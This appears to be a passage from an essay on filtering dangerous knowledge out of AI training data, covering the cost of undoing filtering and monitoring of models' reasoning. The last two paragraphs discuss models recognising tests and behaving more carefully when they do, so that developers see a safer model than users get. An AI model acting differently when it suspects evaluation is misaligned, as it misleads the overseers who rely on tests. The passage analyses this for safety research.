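The filtering results look more encouraging than the theory, which suggested that general truths were unlikely to stay hidden, but they come from models far smaller than today's best. Specialist knowledge may have stayed hidden because the clues were missing or because these models were too weak to use them. We won't know which until someone trains a filtered frontier model and lets it reason and search.

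### What partial ignorance is worth

A safeguard that someone can undo may still stop people who lack the money, skill or patience to do it. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle than computing. The exam and collection of papers they used belong to a set of resources that cost over $200,000 to make, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. The estimates of $80 and $100 leave out the cost of data. The seven-thousandfold slowdown can overstate the protection, because it applies to a model that never sees the missing text, and further training on that text avoids most of the slowdown.

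Filtering has another advantage for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. Users can't retrain the model without the company's help, so they would have to supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Rathi and Radford argue that the model would then need to reason about the subject at length, which gives monitoring software more to detect. They also suggest offering a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

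Partial ignorance is less useful to someone running a test. *The Evaluation Differential* cites a measurement in which internal signs that a model recognised a test appeared in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations. If one task in a thousand were a test and the signs appeared in exactly 1 per cent of real tasks, then among a million tasks they would appear in 260 tests and 9,990 real tasks. A model that treated them as proof of a test would be wrong in about 97 per cent of those cases.

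The model would remain very uncertain about which tasks were tests, but the test could still mislead. If the model took more care whenever the signs appeared, it would do so in a quarter of the test problems but in only 1 per cent of its real work. The developer would then see a safer model than users would.
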